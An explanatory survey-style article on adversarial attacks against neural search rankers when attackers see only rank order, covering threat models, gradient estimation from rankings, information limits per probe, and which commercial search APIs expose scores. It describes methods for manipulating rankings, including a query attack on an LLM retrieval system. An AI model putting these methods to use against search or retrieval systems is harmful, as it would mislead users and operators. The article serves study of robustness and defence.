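# Attacks on search rankings when only rank positions are visible

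## What does a rank-only attacker see and control?

In a rank-only attack, someone tries to change the order of a search system's results while seeing only that order, not how the system produced it. In web search, product search and search by image, a model usually gives each item a relevance score, a number for how well it fits the query, and the system sorts the items by score. The system usually hides these scores, so an attacker posing as a user sees only the sorted list, as other users do.

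Early attempts to game web search were crude, such as repeating a popular search term dozens of times on a page. In their survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) judge that this keyword stuffing can still move neural rankers a good deal but poses little threat because it is easy to detect. Researchers have turned to adversarial edits, which are small changes that a person would hardly notice and that exploit weaknesses in the neural network doing the scoring. An attacker who sees only ranks can't calculate which edits will work, as someone with a copy of the network could, and has to find them some other way.

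### From a query to a visible list

Suppose someone types "how to descale a kettle" into a search engine that holds millions of pages. Running the best available model on every page would take too long, so the engine works in stages.

First-stage retrieval narrows millions of pages to a short list of candidates. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the bi-encoder as the usual design. One network turns the query into a vector (a list of numbers), another has already turned every page into a vector, and the engine fetches the pages whose vectors best match the query's. This is fast because the page vectors are computed before anyone searches, but compressing a whole page into one vector loses detail.

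A more compute-intensive model then re-ranks the candidates, typically 50 to 1,000 of them. This is usually a cross-encoder, which takes the query and one page as a single input text, so that every word of one can affect how the network treats every word of the other. The network must therefore run once in full for each page. Large language models (LLMs) are also good re-rankers, but *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) notes that applying them to the whole candidate pool is slow and expensive, which is why the first stage narrows the pool. Re-ranking only reorders the retrieved pages, so it can't recover a page that the first stage missed.

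In its common form, which *Re³Rank* (2026) writes out, the re-ranker gives each candidate one real-valued score and sorts from highest to lowest. For the kettle query, let the six best candidates come out like this (the numbers are invented), on an engine that shows four results:

| Page | Relevance score | Rank position | On screen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.9 | 1 | yes |
| B | 8.6 | 2 | yes |
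| C | 6.1 | 3 | yes |
| D | 6.0 | 4 | yes |
| E | 3.2 | 5 | no |
| F | 3.1 | 6 | no |

The top four places are the visible range. Page D belongs to the attacker, which makes it the target document.

Some recent re-rankers produce no separate scores. *You Only Forward Once* (2025) describes generative models that take in all the candidates together and write out the order directly. Companies also use the re-ranking stage to add business rules, variety and fairness constraints, as Shah and colleagues point out, so the order on the screen reflects more than relevance.

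### Three levels of access

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, the paper that set out the rank-only setting for text search, sort attackers by what they can get at. The table applies their three levels to the kettle query. A probe is one request that the attacker sends to obtain a ranked list. (Papers usually call this a query, which invites confusion with the user's search query.)

| Access | What the attacker gets for the kettle query |
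|---|---|
| White-box | The ranker itself, so no probe is necessary: every score, plus the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the numbers representing D's words would raise D's score fastest |
| Score-based | A 8.9, B 8.6, C 6.1, D 6.0 |
| Rank-only | A, B, C, D |

Each level includes what the next one offers. Anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can sort them.

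The owner of page E learns almost nothing from a rank-only probe that returns A, B, C, D, because E might be fifth, five-hundredth, or eliminated at the first stage. *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2021), the source of the term "visible range", counts this truncation among four practical limits on an attacker, along with missing gradients, missing scores and a small query budget (the number of probes the attacker can make). Wu and colleagues deal with truncation by assuming that attackers choose their targets from the top-ranked documents. Liu and colleagues call getting an unretrieved page into the candidate set a "retrieval attack", and reserve "ranking attack" for moving a page that is already a candidate.

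The attacker usually controls much less than they see. Under the typical assumptions in *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can edit one page before the engine indexes it, but cannot change the ranker, anyone else's pages or users' queries. The paper's own attack is even more limited, since it only inserts text and leaves the page's original wording unchanged.

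### The attacker's problem, written out

A page's rank is a count of the pages that beat it. Let $L$ be the list, $q$ the query, $d$ a document and $f(q,d)$ the relevance score. Then

$$\text{Rank}(q,d) = 1 + \#\{\, d' \in L : f(q,d') > f(q,d) \,\}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". Three pages score above D's 6.0, so D has rank 4. The attacker wants that count as low as possible:

$$\min_{p}\ \text{Rank}(q,\, d+p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Sim}(d,\, d+p) \ge \epsilon$$

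- $p$ is the perturbation, meaning the edit. The plus sign is not arithmetic. In text, $d+p$ is the page after the attacker has swapped some words or inserted a sentence.
- $\text{Sim}$ measures how close the edited page is to the original. Wu and colleagues use a neural network that turns each text into a vector, and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
- $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity that still counts as the same page.

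Bigdeli and colleagues want the edit to leave D's original message, which they call the payload, intact. Without this constraint, D's owner could paste in page A's text and rank about as well as A, but would lose the message worth promoting. The researchers also bar the inserted sentence from answering the query or containing it outright, reasoning that readers and filters would spot such a sentence easily. The rule is arguably also justified because a good answer about kettles would improve D's page, which ought then to rise.

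The cosine is only a rough substitute for a reader's judgement, since two sentences that differ by one "not" can have very similar vectors. This is presumably why the field also uses other checks. Liu and colleagues list spam detectors, grammar checkers, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model, and human ratings. The constraint for images is simpler. In *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020) let each pixel change by at most $\epsilon$, so a larger $\epsilon$ gives the attacker more room, whereas in the text version it gives less.

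Papers define a successful attack differently. Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the page ends up higher than it began, even by one place. Bigdeli and colleagues require the edited page to rank in the top $k$, or $\text{Rank}(q, d+p) \le k$. If D climbs from fourth to third, the attack succeeds under the first definition but fails under the second with $k=2$. *Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires one edit to raise the page for a group of related queries, such as "descale a kettle" and "remove limescale", and grades the attack by the share of those queries for which it works.

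Rank changes only in whole positions. Most small edits leave it unchanged, while others shift it by one or more places, so it has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. Both the 2020 image paper and *PRADA* say that an attacker cannot optimise rank directly for this reason, and both replace it with a smoother objective.

### Where "decision-based" comes from

Most papers call rank-only attacks "decision-based", a term from image classification. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) divided existing attacks on classifiers into those that use gradients, those that use scores, and those that are developed on a substitute model and then tried on the real one. They argued for a fourth category for attacks that use only the model's final decision, such as the label "tiger cat".

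The Boundary Attack starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which can be random noise if any wrong label will do. It then takes small random steps towards the original photo and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. The image moves along the border between right and wrong labels until it looks almost exactly like the original. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the final changes were about as small as those from gradient-based attacks, but the method needed a great many probes.

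Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, made the border do more work. A classifier computes a probability $F_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and outputs the class with the largest. If the original image has label $c^*$, define for any altered image $x'$

$$S(x') = \max_{c \neq c^*} F_c(x') - F_{c^*}(x').$$

The attack succeeds when $S(x') > 0$, and the border is where $S(x') = 0$. The attacker cannot see $S$ but can tell its sign from whether the label changed. So the attacker finds a point on the border by binary search, adds many tiny random nudges to it, and records which side of the border each one lands on. Averaging the nudges, after reversing those that landed on the side where the attack fails, gives a good estimate of the gradient's direction, which would normally require white-box access.

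Chen and colleagues count substitute-model attacks as "decision-based", while Brendel and colleagues do not. Ranking papers follow the broader usage, in which the term describes what the attacker sees but not how the attack works. *PRADA*, for example, calls its setting decision-based and trains a surrogate (substitute) model that imitates the real ranker.

### What changes when the output is a ranking

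In the classification case, $S$ depends on the altered image and a fixed model, whereas D's position also depends on other people's pages. D passes C when its score exceeds C's, which is 6.1. If C's owner rewrites the page, that threshold changes. If somebody publishes a new page that scores 7, D drops to fifth and off the screen, though neither D nor the ranker has changed. Zhou and colleagues (2020) argue that attacks built for classifiers do not carry over to ranking because an item's rank depends on its rivals. Liu and colleagues (2023) include this dependence in their tests through a "dynamic" setting, in which documents are added and removed and the operator retrains the ranker. In one variant, the operator uses the attacked pages as examples of what to rank low.

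D's rank can also change at several scores. It rises as D's score passes 6.1, 8.6 and 8.9, and it falls if the score drops below 3.2. This helps the attacker in one respect, since moving from fourth to third shows progress, while a classifier's label doesn't show partial progress. But the gaps between these scores are uneven, and the attacker can't see their sizes in the list A, B, C, D. D needs to gain barely more than 0.1 to reach third place and then another 2.5 to reach second.

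An attacker could restore a single decision boundary by picking one rival, C, and checking only whether D now outranks it. Wu and colleagues break the problem into pairwise comparisons of this kind. But the averaging method from *HopSkipJumpAttack* also needs arbitrarily small changes to the input, which are possible with pixels but not with words. And if a re-ranker processes the whole list at once, an edit to D might change how A compares with B, so even the pairwise boundary may shift.

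An attacker who wants to wreck a whole list has no obvious way to measure success. *QAIR* (2021), which describes an attack on image search where the attacker sees only the top $k$ unlabelled pictures, identifies this as the main extra difficulty compared with classification. It scores the attack by how much the sets of top results before and after it overlap.

### Editing the document or editing the query

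So far the attacker has edited page D. Much of the literature, especially on images, uses the same name for attacks that edit the query instead of the documents. Zhou and colleagues (2020) call editing the documents a Candidate Attack and editing the query a Query Attack. In a shop with image search, a dishonest seller could alter a product photo in the catalogue. A party between the shopper and the shop, such as a malicious advertising company, could alter the photo that the shopper uploads.

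The similarity constraint applies to whatever the attacker edits, which can be the query instead of a document. In *GraphRAG-LTM*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attack a system that retrieves passages for an LLM to answer from. They replace words in the question with synonyms, require the new question to stay close in meaning to the old one, and leave the passages unchanged. Side effects are a bigger worry here because changing the query changes every document's score. Zhou and colleagues found that a slightly altered picture of a lamp could bring up shelves and toasters, so they added a term to their objective to keep the other top results in place.

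An edit to page D affects everyone who searches for kettles, but an edited query affects only the search that uses it, so an attacker who wants to mislead other people has to get them to use the altered query. Zhou and colleagues (2021) suggest doing this through web pages carrying doctored product photos that shoppers might then search with. Feedback is also easier to get on the query side, because each altered query is itself a probe, while an altered page must be indexed before its new rank shows. A successful query-side attack on a commercial image search is therefore weak evidence that a seller could push a product up the same list.

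Either kind of attack can aim to promote, demote or reorder results. Demotion is the same problem as promotion with "minimise" changed to "maximise", but it differs in practice. On the document side, it requires altering a competitor's page or photo, which most attackers lack the access to do. Overtaking the competitor lowers it by exactly one place. Query-side demotion needs no such access, and it is the goal of both *QAIR* and *GraphRAG-LTM*. Truncation also hinders demotion less than promotion. Demotion has succeeded once the page leaves the visible range, whereas an attacker promoting a page from below that range gets no signal until it appears.

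Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe the Order Attack, in which the attacker alters the query image to put a few items near the top into a chosen order, such as A, D, C, B instead of A, B, C, D. The items' absolute positions need hardly change, which makes the attack less conspicuous, but Zhou and colleagues argue that such small shifts are enough to move clicks and sales between products. Some orders are impossible to produce because image rankers of this type represent pictures as points in a space and sort them by distance from the query. If three products lie along a straight line in the order 1, 2, 3, no query point can be nearest to 1, then 3, then 2, because any point closer to 3 than to 2 is also closer to 3 than to 1.

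## What is lost when scores are hidden?

An attacker who sees only rank positions misses improvements too small to change the ranking. The attacker often can't tell a helpful edit from a useless or harmful one, and so has trouble accumulating the small gains that visible scores would reveal.

### Rank as a step function of score

Let four competing pages score 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.40 (invented numbers again), and let the target document score 0.45, which puts it fourth. As long as the competitors don't change, the target's rank depends only on its own score:

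| Target's score | Rank position | Width of the step |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.90 | 1 | open-ended |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 0.69 to 0.70 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 to 0.69 | 4 | 0.29 |
| below 0.40 | 5 | open-ended |

An edit that raises the target page's score from 0.45 to 0.68 leaves it in fourth place, so an attacker who sees only positions notices no change. A second edit adds just 0.03, bringing the score to 0.71, and the page moves up two places. The attacker would give the second edit all the credit, though the first raised the score nearly eight times as much.

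Rank has no gradient to follow because it is a step function of score, with a slope of zero on every step and an undefined slope at the edges. By the chain rule, the gradient of rank with respect to the page is that slope times the gradient of the score, so on every step it is zero, however informative the score gradient is. An attacker who can see scores can estimate the score gradient by making a tiny change to the page and dividing the change in score by the size of that change. The same calculation with ranks nearly always gives zero, because a tiny change usually leaves the score on the same step.

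Now suppose the attacker has ten possible edits, each of which adds 0.03 to the page's score, and that their effects add up. The attacker tries them one at a time and keeps an edit only if the rank improves. The first edit raises the score from 0.45 to 0.48, but the page stays fourth, so the attacker undoes it. The same happens with the other nine. After ten probes the attacker has kept no edits, although all ten together would have raised the score to 0.75 and moved the page to second place. *PRADA* uses a strict acceptance rule of this kind, though it also has a surrogate model to guide it.

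A looser rule, which keeps any edit that doesn't lower the rank, would accept all ten. But it would also accept an edit that lowers the score by 0.03, since a page scoring 0.42 is still fourth, and the rank would drop only after a second such edit. Testing edits in batches avoids some of these problems, but a successful batch doesn't show which edits helped. The combined effect of real edits may also differ from the sum of their separate effects, because a neural ranker processes each word in context.

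### How much one probe can reveal

Suppose that only the target changes between probes and that the ranker scores each document independently. The competitors then keep their order, which the attacker knows from the first probe. If the visible range is $N$, the only news in a later probe is the target's place, which is one of $N$ positions or "absent". That makes $N+1$ outcomes, so a probe yields at most

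$$\log_2(N+1)\ \text{bits},$$

where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The limit is about 3.5 bits for $N=10$ and 6.7 bits for $N=100$, so a list ten times as long doesn't even double it. By comparison, a score between 0 and 1 given to four decimal places can carry about 13.3 bits.

A probe reaches the limit only if all the outcomes are equally likely, which they aren't after a small edit. If the attacker is already 95% sure that the page won't move, finding out whether it moved gives about 0.29 bits of information on average.

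For example, a page with ten replaceable words and twenty options for each has about ten trillion versions, so singling out one takes about 43 bits. That requires at least 13 probes at the limit for $N=10$, but about 150 at 0.29 bits each. A real attack could need fewer, since the attacker doesn't need the single best version and can rule out many by knowing the language. Still, judging by these two figures, the limit itself seems to be less of an obstacle than the many probes that return almost no information.

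The bound fails for a ranker that takes the whole list as input at once, such as a generative re-ranker that outputs an order directly. An edit to the target can make two competitors swap places, so the attacker can't treat the rest of the list as fixed. Ten documents have 3,628,800 possible orders, which raises the limit to 21.8 bits, or more if other documents can enter the list. Much of that information is probably useless to the attacker because it concerns how the competitors compare with each other. The target may also have no separate score to push up.

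The bound also fails when the attacker edits the query, since a new query changes every document's score. An Order Attack on five products could in principle produce any of 120 orders, so a single ranking could carry up to 6.9 bits of information, even if all five products stay on screen.

### What the order still reveals

The competitors bracket the target's score. A page in fourth place scores no more than the third page and no less than the fifth, and the attacker can read both of those pages. But the attacker can't recover the scale of the scores. Cubing all five scores in the example gives 0.729, 0.343, 0.329, 0.091 and 0.064, which leaves their order unchanged. The same is true of any other order-preserving transformation, whatever edits the attacker makes. So no number of rank-only probes can distinguish a ranker from one that cubes its scores, or show how much an edit changed the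 score.

Products one place apart in a ranking can have very uneven gaps between their scores. Zhou and colleagues published the similarity scores behind one list from JD SnapShop, the search-by-photo service of the Chinese retailer JD.com, although their attack used only positions. The top five products scored 0.7132, 0.6336, 0.6079, 0.5726 and 0.5700. The gap between the first and second is 0.0796, about 30 times the gap of 0.0026 between the fourth and fifth. Adding 0.003 to the fifth product's score would move it up a place, but adding the same amount to the second, third or fourth would not change the order. When the researchers altered the query photo, the first product's lead grew from 0.08 to 0.11, but the ranking did not show this because the product stayed first.

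How much an attacker loses depends on how closely the scores in the list are spaced. Rank is a fairly good stand-in for score when the gaps between neighboring scores are smaller than the effect of a typical edit. When the gaps are larger, an edit usually leaves the rank unchanged, so the attacker can't tell whether it helped.

Ties are an extreme case. For a photo of a machine-learning textbook, the 22nd to 50th results all scored 0.9202525, and Zhou and colleagues report that their attack can't reorder items with equal scores. They don't explain why. A coincidental tie should be easy to break, since almost any change to the query would favour one item over the other. More likely, the ranker stores the same vector for all the tied items, perhaps because sellers reused one photo. Any altered query is then equally far from all of them, and some rule outside the scoring, such as product number,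 decides their order. (Photos that look the same can still have different vectors, as two apparently identical photos in the first list scored 0.5700 and 0.5521.) An attacker who sees only ranks can't tell that items are tied, and could waste a whole query budget trying to swap them. The seller of a tied product can break the tie by editing its photo, because the edited photo gets a new vector and even a slight gain in score moves it ahead.

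One more thing survives when the scores are hidden. If $g$ is a smooth order-preserving change with positive slope, the gradient of the changed score is

$$\nabla\, g(f(x)) = g'(f(x))\,\nabla f(x).$$

The factor $g'(f(x))$ changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so an attacker who sees only ranks can't recover the length but may still be able to recover the direction.

### Finding a direction from rankings

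Researchers in optimisation have studied how well one can improve a hidden score using rankings alone. They represent the item being scored as a point $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and its score as $f(x)$. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, define an $(m,k)$-ranking oracle, which takes $m$ points and returns the best $k$ in order. Comparing two points is the $(2,1)$ case. Their main application is people ranking AI-generated pictures, but a search engine that shows only its top results also fits the definition.

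Their algorithm, ZO-RankSGD, repeats four steps:

1. Make $m$ variants $x+\alpha\xi_i$, where each $\xi_i$ is a random direction and $\alpha$ sets how far the variants lie from $x$.
2. Ask the oracle for the best $k$ in order.
3. List every pair whose order the answer settles. With five variants and the top three returned, that is nine pairs out of ten, since only the two unreturned variants remain uncompared.
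4. Subtract the loser's direction from the winner's in each pair, average the results, and move $x$ a short way along the average:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}(\xi_i-\xi_j)$$

Here $E$ is the set of pairs in which $i$ beat $j$. (The paper minimises $f$, so its signs are the other way round.)

An attacker can estimate the gradient of a hidden score from rank order alone. If the score is $2a+b$, its gradient is $(2,1)$. Variants in the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ change the score by 2, 1 and −2, so they rank first, second and third. Subtracting the lower-ranked direction from the higher-ranked one in each pair gives $(1,-1)$, $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which average to $(1.33,0)$. This estimate is 27 degrees away from the true gradient, but moving in that direction still raises the score. With random directions, the error shrinks as the number of variants grows.

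Tang and colleagues prove that the smallest gradient found in $T$ rounds has an expected length of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof requires $f$ to be twice continuously differentiable, with limits on how fast its gradient can change and how good its value can get. The method is guaranteed only to approach a point where the gradient is zero, which could be just a local maximum.

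A short visible range also increases the error. The part of the error that depends on the oracle is of order $d/(km)+d/k$. Testing more variants shrinks the first term but not the second, so an attacker who sees only the top few gains less and less from adding variants.

Comparisons carry less information than scores, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, but Ye (2025) finds that rank-only methods needn't be much slower. The finding comes from two December 2025 papers whose titles both begin *Explicit and Non-asymptotic Query Complexities*. The first analyses a simpler method, for exact scores, that ranks $N$ random variants, averages the directions of the best quarter and subtracts the average of the worst quarter. The second extends the analysis to noisy scores. The table gives the number of variants the method must evaluate, up to constant factors.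 Papers call this number the query complexity, and it counts each variant in a ranked list separately.

| Kind of problem | Ranks only | Compared with using scores |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, one well-rounded peak | $\frac{dL}{\mu}\log\frac{dL}{\mu\delta}\log\frac1\varepsilon$, plus a smaller term | more by logarithmic factors |
| Exact scores, any smooth shape | $\frac{dL}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{dL}{\delta\varepsilon}$ | more by a logarithmic factor |
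| Noisy scores, one well-rounded peak | $\frac{dLG^2}{\mu^2\varepsilon}$ | same |
| Noisy scores, any smooth shape | $\frac{dLG^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ | same |

$L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, $\mu$ is the smallest curvature around the peak, $G$ limits the size of the noisy gradients, $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. The noise is mild because it affects all the variants in a round in the same way. It could represent a search engine that changes between probes, but not one that misorders two variants at random.

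A rank-only attacker couldn't run either method exactly as analysed. The step length depends on the length of the gradient in the noisy case and on score differences in the exact case, and ranks reveal neither, as the cubing example shows. ZO-RankSGD avoids the problem with a preset step length, and Tang and colleagues also suggest trying several lengths and using the oracle to pick the best. The constants in both of Ye's proofs are also unreliable, because the proofs assume that the top quarter of a large sample from a standard normal distribution lies above 2, when it starts at about 0.67. The growth rates are more reliable, since a lower threshold seems to repair the argument while worsening only the constants.

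In every row, the number of queries grows in proportion to $d$, which matters for images because a 224-by-224 colour photo consists of 150,528 numbers. Zhou and colleagues instead searched over a coarser grid of 3,072 numbers, and performance dropped significantly when they didn't.

A full ranking can also give far more information than a set of yes-or-no answers. Pan, Xia and Chan (2026), in *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, test points in opposite pairs, one step forward and one step back along the same line. Comparing the two points in a pair shows which way is uphill along that line. Suppose north ranks above south, and east ranks above west. Uphill then lies in the 90-degree sector between north and east. If the full order is north, east, west, south, the east–west pair falls between north and south, so the slope must be at least as steep northwards as eastwards. This narrows the sector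 to 45 degrees with no extra evaluations.

Full rankings can save many evaluations when the number of dimensions, $d$, is large. To find the gradient's direction to within an angle $\varepsilon$, the within-pair answers alone take on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ evaluations, while full rankings take about $d+\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$, ignoring logarithms. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0001$, that is 100 million evaluations versus 20,000. This saving holds only if the landscape curves by nearly the same amount in every direction, relative to its slope. Pan and colleagues prove that without a limit on curvature relative to slope, full rankings have no such general advantage. An attacker who sees only ranks cannot directly check which case applies.

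### Do pages in a shared index meet these conditions?

The theory assumes that the attacker can move a little in any direction and can rank variants against each other. Text doesn't meet the first condition, because replacing "kettle" with "boiler" moves a page's vectors by the full distance between the two words, and there is no word a tenth of the way between them. A step along the average direction $\hat g$ will almost always lead to vectors that match no real word, so the attacker has to round to the nearest word, which could undo the gain. The ranker may be a smooth function of its vectors, but the attacker can't reach most of the points where that would help. ZO-RankSGD could still work on text as a heuristic, but its guarantee no longer applies.

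Images are closer to continuous, but their colour values still come in steps of 1/255. On JD SnapShop, Zhou and colleagues let each value change by at most one step, so each could go down one step, stay the same or go up one step. Because a photo has thousands of these values, their combined effect on the score can still be quite gradual.

The second condition is the bigger problem. In the worked example, versions of the target scoring 0.48 and 0.66 both rank fourth against the competitors, but the second would beat the first in a single list containing both. Ranking variants against each other removes the steps, and a search index doesn't normally allow it. The attacker would need all $m$ versions in the index at once, while the usual assumption is that the attacker edits one page. With one version live at a time, the attacker compares positions recorded at different times, against competitors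 that may have changed, and again can't tell 0.48 from 0.66. Even if all the versions were live, the operator's rules on variety might separate near-identical pages for reasons unrelated to relevance.

Attackers who alter queries can try as many variants as their query limit allows, but each variant returns its own list of documents, so the search engine never ranks the variants against each other. To compare two variants, the attacker has to reduce each list to a number, such as the target document's position, and that number also changes in steps.

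The theory fits best where an attacker can give the ranker their own list of candidates, all variants of one text. An LLM that sorts whatever passages a user pastes in comes close, but it reads the list as a whole and may not give the same order twice. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) shows that repetition can correct random errors. If each comparison is right more often than not, however close the two items are, a majority vote over enough repeats is almost always right. At 70% accuracy, a vote over 21 comparisons is right about 97% of the time, but the attacker learns only one bit from all 21. Voting doesn't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for whichever passage comes first, unless the attacker also varies the order of the passages.

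## Do commercial search services reveal only ranks?

The large public search pages list results in order without showing scores, so the rank-only assumption fits them. It fits search tools that companies buy or run themselves much less well, because many of these return a score with every result.

Zhou and colleagues write that image-search results rarely include exact similarity scores, and *QAIR* treats the scores as unobtainable in a black-box attack. Yet JD SnapShop's API (application programming interface, which lets software send searches and receive results as data) returned a score with every product, and the scores quoted earlier came from it. Zhou and colleagues ignored these scores to make the attack harder, because other services might not provide them. Their experiment therefore fairly tests rank-only attacks, but anyone on JD's free plan could have used the scores.

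| Service | Relevance scores? | Results visible | Requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google results page | No | 10 per page, often fewer than 100 in all | Software needs Google's permission |
| Google Custom Search API | No | 10 per request, 100 per search | 100 a day free, up to 10,000 paid; existing customers only, until 1 January 2027 |
| Bing Search APIs | No, while they ran | None now | None since 11 August 2025 |
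| Tavily (web search for AI developers) | Yes | Up to 20 per request | Depends on the plan |
| JD SnapShop API, as tested in 2021 | Yes | 50 by default, adjustable | 500 a day on the free plan |
| eBay Browse API | No | 200 per request, 10,000 per search | 5,000 a day by default |
| Hosted re-rankers (Cohere, Voyage AI) | Yes | Every document the customer submits | Depends on the plan |
| Elasticsearch, OpenSearch, Solr | Yes, to the operator | 10 by default, thousands on request | The operator decides |
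| ChatGPT and Perplexity answers | No | The sources the answer lists | Depends on the plan |

### Search pages and shops

Google's results page gives at most ten results per request, as Beus (2026) explains in *Why Google ranking data collection is changing*, written for the rank-tracking firm SISTRIX. For many searches, the list also ends before the hundredth result. A page that disappears from the top 100 may not have dropped in rank, because the list may have become shorter.

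The Custom Search API is Google's official way for software to run searches. According to Google's *Custom Search JSON API* documentation, existing customers get 100 free requests a day and can buy more at $5 per thousand. Supergood, a software vendor, says the API returns up to 10 results per request and 100 per search, so the free allowance covers a hundred lists of 10 results or ten lists of 100. Zhou and colleagues gave each simulated attack 1,000 probes, which would take ten days using only free requests or cost $4.50 if run in one day. However, the API searches a custom engine that the customer sets up, and its rankings can differ from those on google.com.

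Site owners can also get official rank information without any probes from Search Console, Google's free reporting tool. It gives the average position of their pages and, according to Practical Ecommerce, records the topmost position at which searchers saw a page. The decimal in an average such as 8.4 comes only from combining positions seen by different people, in different places and on different days.

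Hidden scores and short lists don't always go together. eBay's Browse API gives no relevance scores, but it lets a developer page through up to 10,000 items for one search. A seller could therefore watch a product climb from 900th place, which is impossible on a service that shows only 50. JD SnapShop gave a score for each product but showed only 50 products by default. Customers could change that number, but Zhou and colleagues did not. *QAIR* assumes much longer lists, of 1,000 images each, when it trains its surrogate.

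### Services that return scores

Companies such as Cohere and Voyage AI sell re-ranking as a service. The customer sends a query and a list of documents, and the service returns each document's place in the submitted list along with a relevance score. Customers want the score so they can drop weak results as well as reorder good ones. Cohere's scores run from 0 to 1, and Cohere warns customers that a document scoring 0.9 isn't necessarily twice as relevant as one scoring 0.45. Microsoft's Azure AI Search returns one score from its first stage and another, between 0 and 4, from its optional re-ranker.

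A customer of one of these services can submit two versions of a page and compare their scores, so the earlier versions scoring 0.48 and 0.66 would no longer look identical.

But a shop that uses Cohere's re-ranker receives the scores and shows its shoppers only the order, so a dishonest seller on that shop is still a rank-only attacker. If the seller can work out which re-ranker the shop uses, they could open their own account and get scores from the same model. They still wouldn't know which candidates the shop retrieves, how it turns a product listing into text, or what business rules it applies after re-ranking, so they would have score-based access to the re-ranker but rank-only access to the whole system. Some re-rankers also have public weights, which would give the seller white-box access to that part. I expect this mix of access levels to be common, but the three-level scheme from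 *PRADA* doesn't cover it.

Search software that a company runs on its own servers also produces scores. Elasticsearch and OpenSearch attach a score to every result by default and can break it down term by term, while Solr includes scores on request. Whether visitors can see the scores depends on the website. Many sites send results as data for the browser to lay out. If a site forwards the software's raw response, that data includes the scores, even if the page never displays them. To confirm that users have rank-only access, an operator therefore has to check the data the server sends as well as the displayed page.

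Algolia, a hosted search service popular with shops, doesn't fit neatly into either category. It sorts products by a series of tie-breaking rules, such as the number of typing errors and then the closeness of the matching words. It has no single relevance score to hide, but it can return the value for each rule, and these values explain much of the order.

Some web search services also reveal scores. Tavily, which sells search results to developers of AI agents, returns a relevance score for each page. The scores describe Tavily's own ranking, so they don't reveal how Google would score the same page.

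### Google and Microsoft narrow access

Most public evidence on bulk access to Google's rankings comes from rank trackers, firms that check positions for website owners. They need the same data that a rank-only attacker would need, and since 2025 they have found it steadily harder to get.

Google's spam policy, as quoted by the rank-tracking software maker WebCEO, forbids automated searches "for rank-checking purposes" without express permission. Rank trackers ran such searches anyway for years. Search Engine Land's *Google vs. SEO tools* reported at the time that a change at Google on 15 January 2025 had blocked many of these trackers and left several tools without data (SEO is search engine optimisation, the business of improving a site's rankings).

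In September 2025 Google stopped accepting a URL setting that showed 100 search results on one page. Search Engine Journal's *Google Modifies Search Results Parameter, Affecting SEO Tools* dates the first reports to around 10 September. Whitey (2025), a member of the WebmasterWorld forum, quotes a Google spokesperson as saying the setting was "not something that we formally support". A tracker that wants the top 100 now needs ten requests instead of one. Beus's October 2026 account still gives ten results as the maximum.

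Google has since begun routing nearly every result link through an opaque Google address, a change it confirmed on 26 August 2026, according to *google.com/goto Is Live* (2026). A person can still click a link to see where it leads, but software can't read the destination from the link. The same article estimates that trackers need 500 to 1,000 requests to identify all the results for one search term.

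The latest change affects the ranks themselves. *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes results pages that look normal but list the wrong websites. Nozzle, a rank tracker, found such swaps on 8.0% of the pages it had collected since 13 September 2026, against 0.17% before. It collected 27.5 million pages in under four weeks and had enough history to judge 17.8 million of them. The sites it was tracking disappeared from the top ten on 58.6% of the swapped pages, so about 4.7% of pages (8.0% × 58.6%) showed a drop that hadn't happened. *Google returns wrong results on 11% of DemandSphere's daily rank checks* (Rijo, 2026) and *Ahrefs says Google poisons 5% to 20% of results* (Rijo, 2026) give comparable rates for two other firms.

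Google had made no public statement about the swaps by mid-October, and nobody outside the company has shown why it makes them. Beus thinks Google mainly wants to keep AI competitors out of the index and stop them from training models on search results. Schwartz (2026), in *Third-Party Google Rank Tracking Not Fully Working Now*, also suspects that Google is targeting AI bots and affects the trackers only incidentally. Montti (2026), in *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning*, connects the disruption to Google's efforts against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's output. A rank-only attacker who relies on automated probes can now run fewer of them, and some return false ranks. Someone who types in a few searches by hand probably sees the same order as everyone else.

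Google has had less success in court. It sued SerpApi, which sells data from Google's results pages, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claim over ordinary search results for good on 20 July 2026. The problem, according to Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*, was that Google hadn't plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system acted with the authority of the copyright owners whose work appears in the results.

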